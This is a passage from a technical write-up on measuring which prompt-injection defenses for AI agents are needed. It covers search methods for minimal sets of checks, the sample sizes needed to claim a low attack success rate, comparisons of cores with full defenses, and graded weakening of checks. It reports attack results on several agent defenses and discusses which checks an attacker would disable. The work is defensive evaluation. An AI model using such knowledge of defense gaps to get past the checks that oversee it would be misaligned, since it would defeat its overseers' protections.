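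With the order A, B, C, D, E, the test of {A, B} succeeds and removes C, D and E. The test of {A} also succeeds and removes B, so the search ends after two tests. With the order B, C, D, E, A, the test of {B, C} fails, and the test of {B, C, D} succeeds and removes E and A. Tests of {D}, {B, D} and {C, D} all fail, so B and C stay, and the search takes five tests, as many as one-pass deletion. QuickXplain always returns the core that one-pass deletion would find by trying the checks in reverse order of preference.

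For a core of k checks out of n, QuickXplain needs at most about 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. With 64 checks, the limits compare as follows:

| Checks in the core | One-pass deletion | QuickXplain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 14 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 16 | 64 | 96 |

By this formula, QuickXplain is guaranteed to need fewer tests than one-pass deletion when the core contains less than an eighth of the checks. Few agent defenses have enough checks for this to matter. With ten checks and a core of two, QuickXplain can take up to 13 tests, so one-pass deletion is the safer choice unless the experimenter has a good guess about which checks belong to the core.

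### From one core to all of them

The methods that list every core rely on a duality between cores and minimal cut sets. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it does the same. In a monotone defense, the cores are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets, and the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of the cores. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) credits this duality to Reiter (1987) and to Liffiton and Sakallah (2008).

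If T contains no check from some cut set, then every check in that cut set is off, so too large a share of attacks gets through and T is insufficient. Conversely, if T is insufficient, then the checks outside T form a cut set, and T contains none of them. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one check from every cut set, and a core is a set that meets this condition but would fail it if any check were removed.

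In the five-check defense, the minimal cut sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D} give the two cores {A} and {B, C, D}. Conversely, a set that hits both cores must contain A and one of B, C or D, which gives back the three cut sets.

The same relation can be used to identify necessary checks. In an example from *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023), the logical counterparts of cut sets include {c₁}, {c₄}, {c₂, c₅}, {c₅, c₆} and {c₃, c₆}, and one core is {c₁, c₂, c₄, c₆}. Every core must contain both c₁ and c₄ because each forms a cut set alone.

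To list all the cores, one can list all the minimal cut sets and then compute their minimal hitting sets. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2014) describes a tool, CAMUS, that does this for logical formulas. Computing the hitting sets needs no further attack runs, but both lists can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so listing the cut sets may take too long to finish.

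MARCO, one of the methods covered in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017), produces cores as it goes. It repeatedly picks a largest subset whose status is still unknown and tests it. If the subset is sufficient, MARCO shrinks it to a core and marks every set containing that core as sufficient. If the subset is insufficient, MARCO marks all its subsets as insufficient too. On the five-check defense the search could run like this:

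1. The full set is sufficient. One-pass deletion in the order E, D, C, B, A shrinks it to {A}. This takes six tests and settles every subset that contains A.
2. The largest subset still unsettled is {B, C, D, E}, which is sufficient. Deletion in the order B, C, D, E shrinks it to {B, C, D}, using five more tests.
3. Three of those tests failed, on {C, D, E}, {B, D, E} and {B, C, E}. Every other subset without A lies inside one of these three, so nothing remains to test.

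The search takes 11 tests instead of 32. The three failed subsets lack checks {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, respectively, so the search also finds the minimal cut sets.

No method can list all the cores quickly when there are very many of them. Suppose a defense has ten checks, and any five are sufficient but no four are. Every set of five is then a core, which makes 252 cores. A complete search has to test each of them, and also each of the 210 four-check subsets, because no other test would show that those subsets are insufficient. It therefore needs at least 462 tests. Ten checks can't have more than 252 cores, because no core contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits the size of such a collection to the middle binomial coefficient. For twenty checks, the maximum is 184,756.

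### Finding the cheapest core

The duality also turns the search for the cheapest core into a standard optimization problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if check i belongs to the core and 0 if it does not, and let cᵢ be its cost. The task is then to

minimize Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of every minimal cut set.

If every check has weight 1, minimizing the total weight gives the core with the fewest checks. In the five-check defense, the constraints are a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and a + d ≥ 1. If the weights are instead running times, with A taking 1,000 milliseconds and each of the others taking 1, then {B, C, D} has a total weight of 3, compared with 1,000 for {A}.

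An experimenter doesn't need the full list of cut sets to solve this. The search can begin with no cut sets, find the cheapest set that hits those known so far, and test it. If the test fails, the search adds checks to the failed set for as long as it stays insufficient. The checks still missing at the end form a new minimal cut set, which joins the list. With the costs above, this goes as follows:

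1. The empty set fails. Adding E, D and C still leaves it insufficient, which gives the cut set {A, B}.
2. The cheapest set that hits {A, B} is {B}, which fails. Adding D and E gives the cut set {A, C}.
3. The cheapest set that hits both is {B, C}, which fails. Adding E gives the cut set {A, D}.
4. The cheapest set that hits all three is {B, C, D}, which succeeds.

{B, C, D} must be the smallest core, because any sufficient set has to include a check from every cut set on the list, and no smaller set does.

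Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the lists. This is a minor obstacle for most agent defenses, because a computer can compare all 1,024 subsets of ten checks with a list of cut sets almost instantly, while the attack runs that produce the list may take days.

In defenses such as LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails, where any component can block any input by itself, n tests are enough to produce the whole list. With ten checks, an experimenter can run each one alone on every attack and record which attacks it blocks. An attack gets through a subset exactly when no check in the subset blocks it, so these ten passes determine the attack success rate of all 1,024 subsets. If the threshold is zero, the chosen checks must together block every attack. A higher threshold allows some attacks through, as long as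 the success rate stays within it. This method fails for a gateway like BARBICAN because one stage's verdict determines what another stage receives.

When the lists are too long for an exact solution, a greedy search gives a reasonable answer quickly. At each step it picks the check that hits the most cut sets not yet hit per unit of cost. It can miss the best answer, as in this defense of seven checks with equal costs:

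| Check | Attacks it blocks |
|---|---|
| F | 1 and 4 |
| G | 2 and 5 |
| H | 1, 2 and 3 |
| J | 3 and 6 |
| K | 4 |
| L | 5 |
| M | 6 |

The greedy search takes H first because it blocks three attacks. It then needs three more checks to block attacks 4, 5 and 6, so it ends with four checks. The three checks F, G and J block all six attacks. If the greedy search chooses K, L and M after H, its result is a minimal core, so one-pass deletion cannot improve it.

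If no check belongs to more than d minimal cut sets, the greedy result costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the lowest possible cost. The proof divides the cost of each greedy choice equally among the cut sets it newly hits. Suppose a check in the lowest-cost core has cost c and belongs to d cut sets. When the greedy search first hit one of those sets, this check could still have hit all d of them at c/d each, so that set's share of the cost was at most c/d. The next set's share was at most c/(d − 1), and so on up to c for the last. Adding these limits over every check in the lowest-cost core gives the bound. The factor is about 1.83 for d = 3 and about 2.93 for d = 10.

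### When the checks are exact rules

If every check is a fixed rule and the attack class is formally defined, a computer can prove that no attack in the class gets through, without testing a sample. Suppose an agent can transfer money, and the attack class is every way of moving more than $500 in one day. One check limits each transfer to $200, another allows only two transfers a day, and a third limits the day's total to $450. Each check becomes the constraint "the attack passes this check", and one more constraint requires the total to exceed $500. No list of transfers satisfies all of these constraints, so the three checks together block the whole class.

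Logicians call such a set of constraints unsatisfiable. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a subset that is still unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable if any member is removed. The search can remove checks, but it must keep the requirement that defines the attack. Marques-Silva and Janota call such constraints "hard". In the transfer example, the limits on size and number form one core, because together they allow at most $400. The limit on the total is a core by itself. When a subset of the checks is insufficient, the solver returns a concrete attack, such as three transfers of $200 if only the size limit is active.

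Torlak, Chang and Jackson, in *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications* (2008), look for such cores in designs written in Alloy, a language for describing a system as a set of logical constraints. Their simplest method is one-pass deletion with a fresh proof for each constraint. A faster method checks which constraints each proof used and discards all the others at once. Another, recycling core extraction, also reuses intermediate conclusions from earlier proofs. On average across 21 problems with 4 to 59 constraints, it was the fastest method, about ten times faster than simple deletion.

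Like the group methods, recycling saves more time when the core is small. On a problem with 14 constraints and a core of two, recycling took 10 seconds and simple deletion took 826. On another problem with 14 constraints but a core of ten, recycling took 235 seconds and simple deletion took 190.

Torlak and colleagues also tested an older method that reads the core from a single proof and stops. It was the fastest method they tested, but its cores were on average 2.4 times as large as the minimal ones. The logs of an agent defense can be used in a similar way if a block by any one check is final. Suppose the five-check defense runs B before A, and the log records which check blocked each attack. If the log lists B for attack 1 and A for attacks 2 and 3, then a single run is enough to show that {A, B} is sufficient. Starting from {A, B}, one-pass deletion needs only two more tests to reach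 {A}.

A proof covers only the statement the computer checked, and Torlak and colleagues describe several ways a core can mislead, one of which is through an error in the formal description. In the first version of one of their models, a mistake meant the modeled objects could not exist, so a claim about them was trivially true and the core left out a part that should have mattered. Similarly, if the definition of an attack class contradicts itself, there are no attacks to block and the minimal core is empty.

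A core can also be too small because the solver examined only small cases. Alloy's analyzer limits how many objects of each kind it considers. Torlak and colleagues checked a false claim with a limit of two and got a small core. The core grew as they raised the limit, until at five the analyzer found a counterexample. In the transfer example, a solver that considers at most two transfers would report that the $200 limit alone is sufficient, because it would never check a third. If the core keeps growing as the solver's limit rises, that is a reason to raise the solver's limit further.

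Agents that run for a long time raise the harder question of whether a property holds after any number of steps. A model checker can prove this by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The inductive validity cores of Ghassabani and colleagues are for proofs of this kind. Making a core minimal means trying to prove the property again without each constraint in turn. If an attempt runs out of time, it remains unknown whether that constraint is needed.

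The same optimization problem arises in network security. In 2002 Sheyner, Jha and Wing used model checking to build attack graphs, which show every sequence of steps an intruder can take to reach a goal. Each security measure blocks some of those sequences, so the smallest set of measures that stops the intruder is a minimum hitting set of the sequences. They too used a greedy search to approximate it. Their method assumes that the graph contains every possible attack, which is easier to justify for a network with a known list of vulnerabilities than for a language model that reads free text.

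### When the defense is not monotone or the tests vary

One-pass deletion, delta debugging and QuickXplain still return a sufficient set when the defense is not monotone, because each returns a set it has already tested, but they can no longer guarantee that the set is minimal.

One pass of deletion can leave a check that the final subset doesn't need. Suppose filter P holds every attack, reviewer Q wrongly releases one, and rule R blocks that one. If the search tries removing R first, the attack gets through, so R stays. The search then removes Q and keeps P, ending at {P, R}. R is unnecessary once Q is gone, so a second pass would remove it. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees that removing any one remaining check would let an attack through. Delta debugging gives the same guarantee.

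Two or more checks might still be removable together. In the earlier defense with filter P and two reviewers who correct each other's mistakes, for example, P alone is sufficient. Zeller notes that ruling this out for a candidate of k checks takes 2^k − 2 tests, which is 6 for three checks and 1,022 for ten. Running them all is worthwhile for a small candidate core.

The hitting-set methods fail more seriously, because they infer whether untested subsets are sufficient. In the defense with two reviewers, removing any one check from the full set makes it insufficient, so each check looks like a cut set by itself. Only the full set hits all three, so a search based on the duality would return it and miss the smaller sufficient set {P}.

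Engineers use a method for circuits that doesn't require monotonicity. *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter on comparing cases in social research, explains it. The researcher lists every combination of conditions that produces the outcome, then merges any two that differ in a single condition. If a defense is sufficient with A and B on, and also with A on and B off, then B is irrelevant whenever A is on. For the defense with two reviewers, the only sufficient combinations are P with both reviewers off and P with both on. These differ in two conditions, so they don't merge, and the result correctly shows that P is sufficient only when both reviewers are on or both are off.

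This method needs a table of tested subsets, and the chapter describes two ways to handle gaps in it. A conservative solution uses only combinations known to produce the outcome. A parsimonious solution also assumes results for untested combinations where this gives a simpler answer. The conservative solution is safer for a defense, since the parsimonious one might rely on a subset that nobody has attacked.

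Variation between test runs can cause errors in any of these searches, even in a monotone defense. Suppose one-pass deletion has removed A from the five-check defense and is now testing whether B can be removed. If attack 1 succeeds only occasionally without B, it may fail in every run of that test, and the search will discard B. The search may then end at {C, D}, which is insufficient. If a test instead wrongly shows that a subset is insufficient, one-pass deletion will only keep an unnecessary check. A search such as MARCO can also miss a core, because it marks every subset of that set as insufficient without testing it.

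## How many attack runs show that a subset still blocks?

A subset test uses only a sample of attacks, and the same attack may fail against a language model in one run and succeed in the next. A test in which no attack succeeds therefore gives only an estimate of the attack success rate, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs. Even if a subset blocks every attack in 20 runs, it could still let through more than one attack in eight.

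### What zero successes rule out

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper limit for the true rate. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

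(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher success rate, n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

A claim that at most 5% of attacks succeed therefore takes 59 clean runs, and a claim of at most 1% takes 299.

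Requiring zero successful attacks also rejects many good subsets. A subset that lets 1% of attacks through has only a 55% chance of passing a 59-run test. The experimenter can allow a few successes in a longer test if the number is fixed beforehand. For the same 5% claim, allowing one success requires 93 runs, two requires 124, and four requires 181. The subset with a 1% rate passes the 181-run test about 96% of the time.

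Runs in which no attack succeeds reveal little about the checks if the attacks would fail even without them. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack in a set of existing test cases succeeded against any configuration, because the agent used a recent model. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defense. Running the sample once with every check off shows whether the attacks can succeed at all.

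### Why the smallest subset that passed may be a lucky one

The bound applies to one subset chosen before the test. A search tests many subsets and keeps one that passed, so it favors subsets that happened to do well. A subset that lets 5% of attacks through has a probability of 0.95^20, or 0.36, of blocking all 20 attacks in a test. If a search tests ten such subsets on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 0.99. If the threshold is below 5%, each of these passes is a mistake.

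A search for a minimum core is most likely to accept a small subset by luck, because it tests small subsets first and stops at the first one that passes. Suppose a defense has ten checks, every pair of checks lets 10% of attacks through, every set of three lets 1% through, and the threshold for a sufficient subset is 5%. With 20 fresh runs per test, the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs blocks every run is over 99%, so the search almost always ends at an insufficient pair and never tries the sets of three. With 59 runs per test, the chance falls to about 9%.

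Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the models chose between rewrites using 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate core with one set of attacks and then test it once on another. Because only one candidate is tested on the second set, 59 runs without a successful attack again support the claim that at most 5% of attacks succeed. If the candidate fails and the experimenter tries another on the same attacks, those attacks are no longer held out. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from reported gains, but single estimates were still off by about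 6 points, so a small second set doesn't give a precise estimate.

An experimenter without enough attacks for a second set can make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests. With ten tests, each subset must pass at the 0.5% level, which takes 104 clean runs instead of 59. If the search reuses the same attacks and each result determines which subset is tested next, it is safe to divide by the number of subsets the search could have tested. Ten checks have 1,024 subsets, so each subset tested needs 194 clean runs. The requirement grows slowly with the number of tests because each clean run multiplies the chance of a lucky pass by 0.95.

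Neither remedy works if the experimenter sets the threshold or the scoring rule after seeing the results. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which presents a defense for agents that use software tools, shows how much the scoring can matter. The paper adds rules about addresses and payees, then tests the defense on banking attacks that were not used to write those rules. On one set of 144 cases, the attack success rate was 0.7% by the benchmark's own check, but 1.4% if a second transfer to a payee the attacker had written also counted as a success. An operator with a 1% threshold would therefore accept the defense only under the benchmark's check.

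### Comparing a core with the full defense

Instead of an absolute threshold, an operator may want to know whether a core protects as well as the full defense. The best comparison runs both on the same attacks, since two separate samples could differ in difficulty. Suppose an experimenter runs 400 attacks against each configuration:

| | Core blocks | Core lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Full defense blocks | 382 | 9 |
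| Full defense lets through | 3 | 6 |

The core let through 15 attacks (3.75%) and the full defense let through 9 (2.25%). McNemar's test uses only the 12 attacks that got past one configuration but not the other. Of these, 9 got past only the core and 3 got past only the full defense. If the configurations were equally good, each of the 12 attacks would be equally likely to get past either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would then be 2 × 299/4,096, or about 0.15, so the difference is not statistically significant.

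With more disagreements, the same test can be decisive. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that manage computer networks, compares a rule that blocks all configuration changes with a defense that marks untrusted text as data. In 240 paired runs, the blocking rule alone failed twice, and the text marking alone failed 34 times. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two defenses were equally good.

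The result of 0.15 does not show that the core and the full defense are equally good, because a small test can miss a large difference. If the full defense lets through none of 20 attacks and the core lets through three of a separate 20, Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.23. Yet the true rate at which attacks get past the core could be as high as 34%. Treating a non-significant difference as no difference also rewards experimenters for collecting less data.

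This mistake can occur in an automated search. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, reduce long simulations of elevators and robots to shorter ones that cause the same failure. Part of their procedure compares the failures and treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that the shorter simulation reproduces the original failure. Under a similar rule for safety checks, the removal of a check would be most likely to be approved when the tests had too few runs to detect harm.

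### Testing whether the core is good enough

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first states a tolerance δ, the largest increase in the attack success rate that the operator would accept. The test then assumes that the core is worse by at least δ and asks whether the data rule this out. In the paired table, let b be the number of attacks that only the core lets through and c the number that only the full defense lets through. The estimated increase is d = (b − c)/n, and an approximate 95% upper limit is

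d + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For the 400 attacks, d is 1.5 percentage points and the upper limit is 2.9. The experimenter can therefore claim that the core is good enough if they chose a tolerance of 3 points beforehand, but not if they chose 2.

The formula fails when the two configurations agree on every attack, because it then gives an upper limit of zero, but the zero-event bound still works. If, in 149 independent attacks, the core lets through nothing that the full defense blocks, the increase is at most 2 points. Disagreements require larger samples. If the two configurations are equally good but disagree on 3% of attacks, the core needs about 460 attacks to have an 80% chance of passing a test with a 2-point tolerance. The number of runs needed rises quickly for rare harms. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs per configuration, by So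 and colleagues' estimate.

A search should always compare each subset with the full defense. If it compares each subset only with the previous one, five removals that each add 1.5 points can all pass a 2-point tolerance while the total rises by 7.5 points. The core should also meet the absolute threshold, because when the full defense is already close to that threshold, a subset can be within the tolerance and still exceed it.

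### When 400 runs count as 55

All of these calculations assume independent runs, but attack samples often contain many versions of the same idea. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) claims "complete mitigation" after 400 evaluations, covering 55 unique attack types, without a successful attack. If the 400 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.75%. If all runs of one type tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 55 independent runs, for which the bound is 5.3%.

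The 240 runs in *NetInjectBench* consist of 80 attack scenarios, each tested on three models. A gate that requires trusted approval records before a configuration change allowed no unsafe action in any run. The formula above puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.24%, while *NetInjectBench* reports 1.58% using a slightly more cautious formula. If a scenario that fails on one model tends to fail on the others, the 240 runs could provide as little evidence as 80 independent runs, for which the formula above gives a bound of 3.7%.

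A standard correction estimates the effective number of independent runs. If n runs fall into groups of m similar attacks, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 20 attack templates with ten rewordings each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs count as about 36 independent runs. Zero successes give an upper bound near 8% on the attack's success rate, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent runs. An experimenter who cannot estimate ρ can use the number of groups as a cautious estimate of the effective number.

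Dependence also affects paired tests. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş analyzed groups of near-copies instead of single prompts, the p-value for removing BARBICAN's memory of past attack patterns rose from 0.018 to 0.09. In one set of experiments by So and colleagues, batches of 120 tasks contained repeats because they came from a pool of 60. Counting each distinct task once would have reversed four of ten decisions to accept the removal of a safeguard. Near-copies should also stay together in either the search set or the confirmation set, or the confirmation set will partly repeat the search set.

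A single run will usually miss an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating each attack helps estimate that risk but doesn't show how the defense handles other attacks, so ten runs each of 20 attacks cannot replace 200 different attacks. *NetInjectBench* runs the model at its least random setting, which makes the runs easier to reproduce but doesn't measure how outcomes vary between them.

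### Errors in scoring

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection methods were. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if the model produced a particular tool call. Some attack types had success rates near zero, but the model had also returned text in the wrong format for unexamined reasons, so the paper warns against reading those low rates as robustness.

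When an attack leaves a trace that a simple program can recognize, such as emojis it told the model to insert, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a program to detect it. Otherwise, it uses a language model as judge. It also runs the same documents without the attack and subtracts the rate at which the behavior occurs anyway.

Suppose a judge recognizes a share s of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is h, the judge reports

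s·h + f·(1 − h).

With s = 80% and f = 0, zero reported successes in 59 runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 6.2% instead of 4.95%, so a 5% claim requires 74 runs with no reported successes. False alarms make a subset look worse than it is. With f = 2%, a rule that requires zero reported successes in 59 runs has a 70% chance of rejecting a subset that blocks everything. People can usually check every reported success, because there are few, but they also need to check a random sample of the reported blocks to estimate s.

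Running more attacks does not correct a biased judge. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a statistical guarantee while randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts, and notes that the theory applies to the observed verdicts. Similarly, an experimenter needs to know the judge's error rates to turn a bound on reported attack successes into a bound on real ones.

### How one wrong result misleads a deletion search

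In one-pass deletion, a wrong result also affects later tests. In the earlier case, the search has removed A from the five-check defense and wrongly discards B because attack 1 happens to fail in every run. If attack 1 succeeds in one run in ten without those two checks, a test that runs it 20 times has a 12% chance of this error. If attack 1 then succeeds when the search tries to remove E, the search will keep E and end at {C, D, E}, which is missing B even though B is needed and includes E even though E does nothing.

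Longer tests make such errors rarer, and stopping each test at the first successful attack limits the total number of runs. One-pass deletion of five checks takes five tests, so with fresh attacks for each, a 1% chance of error per test keeps the overall chance of error to 5%. With a 5% threshold for the attack success rate, each subset that passes then needs 90 runs without a successful attack. A failing subset needs only three runs on average if one attack in three gets through. If the search removes A first, it tests two sufficient subsets and three insufficient ones, which takes about 189 runs instead of 450.

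A strict rule of this kind rejects a subset after one unlucky run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a more forgiving sequential test for agents that rewrite their own prompts. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. If a new prompt is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check the result after every run and stop at any time without raising that chance.

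The same method can test whether a subset's success rate is below 5%. Each clean run multiplies the wealth by 1.026, and each successful attack halves it. If the true rate is 5% or more, the wealth does not grow on average. The wealth reaches 20 after 116 clean runs if no attack succeeds, and each successful attack adds about 27 to the number of clean runs needed. Betting the entire wealth on every run lowers that number from 116 to 59, but then a single successful attack wipes out the wealth and ends the test.

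In ZayxShawn's experiments with one planted improvement, 30% to 42% of the changes that a keep-if-better rule accepted brought no real gain, while the betting test accepted only the planted improvement. The experiments used small models and five repetitions per setting. The betting test's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a search with ten tests would need a wealth of 200 in each to keep the overall chance of error at 5%.

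Valle and colleagues save runs in another way. Their basic method runs every shortened simulation 30 times. A faster version runs each one once and repeats it 30 times only if the failure seems to have disappeared. A search for cores should do the reverse and repeat a promising first result, because when the threshold is low, one clean run is weak evidence that a subset is sufficient.

To show that a core is minimal, the experimenter must also show that removing any one check raises the attack success rate above the threshold. Three successes in 20 runs do not establish this for a threshold of 5%, because a subset exactly at the threshold would produce at least three about 7.5% of the time. Four successes would be enough. A result between a clear pass and a clear failure is undecided, and a cautious experimenter leaves the check on.

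### False alarms and task success

A subset can pass every attack test by blocking nearly everything. In *NetInjectBench*, the rule against all configuration changes reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5%, but it also blocked all 30 changes that had genuine approval. The gate that checked approval records allowed all 30, although the benchmark's 95% interval includes the possibility that it would block up to about 11% of approved changes.

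Two cores with the same attack success rate can also differ widely in usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against both the DeBERTa classifier and a defense called PromptArmor, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL, which redesigns the system around the model, lowered attack success to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

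Comparing cores therefore requires harmless tasks as well as attacks, with a tolerance for each measure. The paired non-inferiority test also works here, with failed tasks in place of successful attacks. If the core and the full defense are equally useful but their results differ on 10% of tasks, about 250 tasks give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss in task success. If the operator accepts a core only when it passes all three tests, for attacks, false alarms and task success, each test can use the usual 5% level, because an unacceptable core would be accepted only if it passed a test it should fail.

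## What does weakening a check by degrees show that removing it does not?

Switching a check off gives one new measurement, the attack success rate without it. A graded ablation weakens the check in steps and measures the attack success rate at each one. Plotting that rate against the dose, which is how much the check has been weakened, shows where protection starts to fail and how quickly.

An experimenter can vary the dose in several ways:

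- by removing more checks at a time;
- by weakening one check, for example by raising the score at which it blocks, making it filter less strictly, or letting it examine only some inputs;
- by strengthening the attack while the defense stays the same, for example by allowing more attempts.

A safeguard can also be made more burdensome to use. Only one of these factors should vary along each curve, or a rise in attack success could have more than one cause.

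### What the shape of the curve can mean

Suppose a classifier gives every input a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The experimenter raises this limit in steps, so the classifier blocks less and less.

If attack success stays at zero for several steps as a classifier's blocking threshold rises, then jumps, another check may be blocking what the classifier now misses. The classifier may also still be catching every attack during those steps. If every attack in the sample scores above 0.9, for example, nothing gets through until the threshold passes 0.9, even in a defense with no other checks. Repeating the measurements with the other checks off distinguishes the two explanations. If attack success still stays at zero for those steps, the classifier is blocking the attacks by itself.

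As the classifier's limit is loosened, a gradual rise in successful attacks often reflects differences in the attacks' scores. The classifier releases each attack once the limit passes that attack's score, so attacks with different scores are released at different points. A gradual rise doesn't rule out redundancy, because other checks may still be blocking some of the attacks that the classifier has released.

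If the first small step in weakening the classifier lets attacks through, some attacks scored just above the original limit and no other active check blocks them. This shows a lack of backup only for those attacks. If the curve of successful attacks then levels off below the sufficiency threshold, the defense can still do without the classifier.

If a check is weakened by having it examine only a random share of inputs, attack success rises predictably, in a straight line, as that share falls. A check that examines 70% of inputs, for example, misses 30% of the attacks that only it can block. Measuring five levels of random coverage therefore reveals no more than measuring full coverage and no coverage.

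### Removing more checks at a time

Check E blocks nothing, so we leave it out. The table groups the 16 subsets of the defense's other four checks by how many checks are missing.

| Checks removed | Subsets that fail | Average attack success | Best subset | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
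| 4 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average can make every single check look weak even when one of them blocks every attack. With three checks removed, half of the attacks succeed on average, although {A} blocks them all. The average is this high because B, C and D each let through two attacks in three when alone. If each of the four checks alone let through half of the attacks, the average would be the same, but there would be no core of one check.

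The graph should therefore also show the best and worst subsets of each size. A developer looking for a core wants the best subset, and that curve stays at zero until the last check is removed, so the minimum core has one member. An attacker who can disable checks will aim for the worst subset, and that curve rises above zero when two checks are removed, so the margin is 2.

The share of failing subsets helps estimate how likely a defense is to survive random faults. So and colleagues tested four written rules with DeepSeek and found that AUTH and VERIFY were each sufficient alone. If adding a rule never raises misuse, the shares of subsets that fail after removing zero, one, two, three and four rules are 0, 0, 1/6, 2/4 and 1. This defense and the one with checks A to D both have a margin of 2 and a minimum core of one, but removing a random pair is three times as likely to break the defense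 with checks A to D.

Useless checks distort these shares. With E included, the shares for zero to five removals are 0, 0, 3/10, 6/10, 4/5 and 1. After three removals, the defense now fails 60% of the time instead of 75%. E blocks nothing, so the defense looks more robust only because some of the removals fall on E.

When a defense has many checks, the experimenter can estimate the average from a random sample of subsets, but the sample will probably miss the best and worst subsets. For example, 20 checks have 15,504 subsets of five. If exactly one of those subsets is sufficient, a random sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of including it, so finding the best subset takes a deliberate search.

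### Do two checks miss the same attacks?

How much a second check adds depends on whether it blocks the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose check X lets 20% of attacks through and check Y lets 10% through. If their failures are independent, both miss an attack 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the time. A higher figure indicates shared blind spots. The experimenter runs both checks on the same attacks and counts the overlaps, as in this invented sample of 1,000:

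| | Y blocks | Y misses |
|---|---|---|
| X blocks | 760 | 40 |
| X misses | 140 | 60 |

In total, 60 attacks (6%) get past both checks, three times the prediction. Y misses 5% of the attacks that X blocks but 30% of those that X misses, so it is weakest on the attacks where the defense most needs it. This comparison requires running both checks on every attack. If Y receives only what X has passed, the data don't show how Y handles the attacks that X blocks.

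The overlap can exceed the prediction even when the checks share no particular flaw. Suppose half of the attacks are easy and half are hard. X misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and Y misses 2% and 18%. Their overall miss rates are 20% and 10%, which predict an overlap of 2% if their failures are independent. Their failures are independent within each half, but together they miss 3.2% of all attacks. Repeating the comparison within each type of attack shows whether difficulty explains the excess. Even when it does, as in this example, an attacker who uses only hard attacks would get 6.3% of them past both checks.

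The overlap in the attacks that checks miss can also be smaller than it would be if the checks failed independently. In the five-check defense, B and C each let through two-thirds of attacks. If their failures were independent, the pair would let through 44%, but it lets through only 33% because B and C block different attacks. B, C and D together would let through 30% under independence, but they let through none. Anyone who multiplied the individual rates instead of testing the subset would reject a real core.

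A small sample rarely shows whether two checks miss attacks independently. If X misses 40 of 200 attacks and Y misses 20, independence predicts four joint misses. Seven or more would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, and eight or more about 2.5%, so even twice the predicted number is only just detectable.

Weakening X in steps shows how well Y catches the attacks that X newly misses at each step. If X's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% and the two checks miss attacks independently, joint misses should rise from 2% to 4%. A rise to 8% would mean that Y misses 30% of the attacks that X newly misses, three times Y's overall rate of 10%. Removing X altogether would show only that overall rate.

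### A defense at three strengths

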